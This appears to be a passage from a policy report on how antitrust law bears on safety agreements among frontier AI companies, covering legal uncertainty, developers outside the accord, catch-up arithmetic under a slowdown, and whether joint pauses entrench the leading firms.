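Most other safety cooperation is probably legal. Companies that share test methods or report accidents to each other do not limit what they sell, so courts would probably apply the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some information through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. So Altman was largely right that OpenAI did not need an exemption to start. The main exception is an agreement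 to limit the speed of development, which a company afraid of slowing down alone most needs from its rivals.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can also deter companies from cooperation that a court would have allowed. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve. Felstead suggests that fear of such lawsuits may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

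The government could reduce the uncertainty in several ways. The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, later became the FTC's chair and is now a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. The Justice Department can also give its view of a specific plan if a company asks. Congress could permit or require pauses that respond to a demonstrated danger and expire after a set time. Requiring them would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

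Encouragement from the White House does not exempt an agreement between companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval by officials did not excuse oil companies that had worked together to raise prices.

### Developers outside the agreement

Several serious developers are outside the accord. Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement, but their companies have not signed the accord. None of its six signatories is Chinese. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

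Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. He wrote that if they gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. If the signatories were four months ahead and agreed to work at half speed while outsiders continued at full speed, the outsiders would catch up in eight months, and the signatories would have gained four months for safety work. If the outsiders depended partly on copying the leaders, and so slowed to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 16 months and the signatories would gain eight months.

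Four extra months could still be valuable, especially if the companies knew about them in advance and planned their safety research around them. But if the agreement ends when outsiders catch up, signatories could see the end coming, and each would have more reason to start racing early as it approached.

An agreement with China would relax this limit. ABC News reports that Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to negotiate, shared tests before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. In November he welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help each country distinguish an accident from an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

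Open-weight models pose a different problem because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them or supervise their use, and users can remove the model's safeguards. An agreement that relies on inspectors inside companies would therefore have to control the decision to publish. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related point about the December findings, arguing against slowing cryptography research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

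### Whether a joint slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, one of the critics who say a joint slowdown could preserve the leading companies' position, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz reports that Sacks said refusing would expose their calls for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture. The dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down could still refuse to do so alone.

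The objection that joint promises protect the leaders is stronger against some rules than others. If every company had to halve its speed, the leaders would keep their positions and could spend less on competing. If companies had to stop at a fixed level of capability until they met a safety standard, the leaders would reach it first and the others could catch up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt a leader that is only weeks ahead, if its competitors were not yet strong enough for the rule to apply to them.

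Audits and evaluations have the opposite effect because they cost small companies proportionately more. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Lawmakers could exempt small developers or subsidize their audits, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

Sacks and his allies also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Both objections can be right if the agreement covers only American companies, since it could protect the leaders from domestic competitors while exposing them to foreign ones. Felstead supports legal protection for safety agreements but wants it to be narrow enough that companies cannot use it for ordinary collusion. If an outside body decided when a pause begins and ends, the leaders could not prolong it for commercial reasons.
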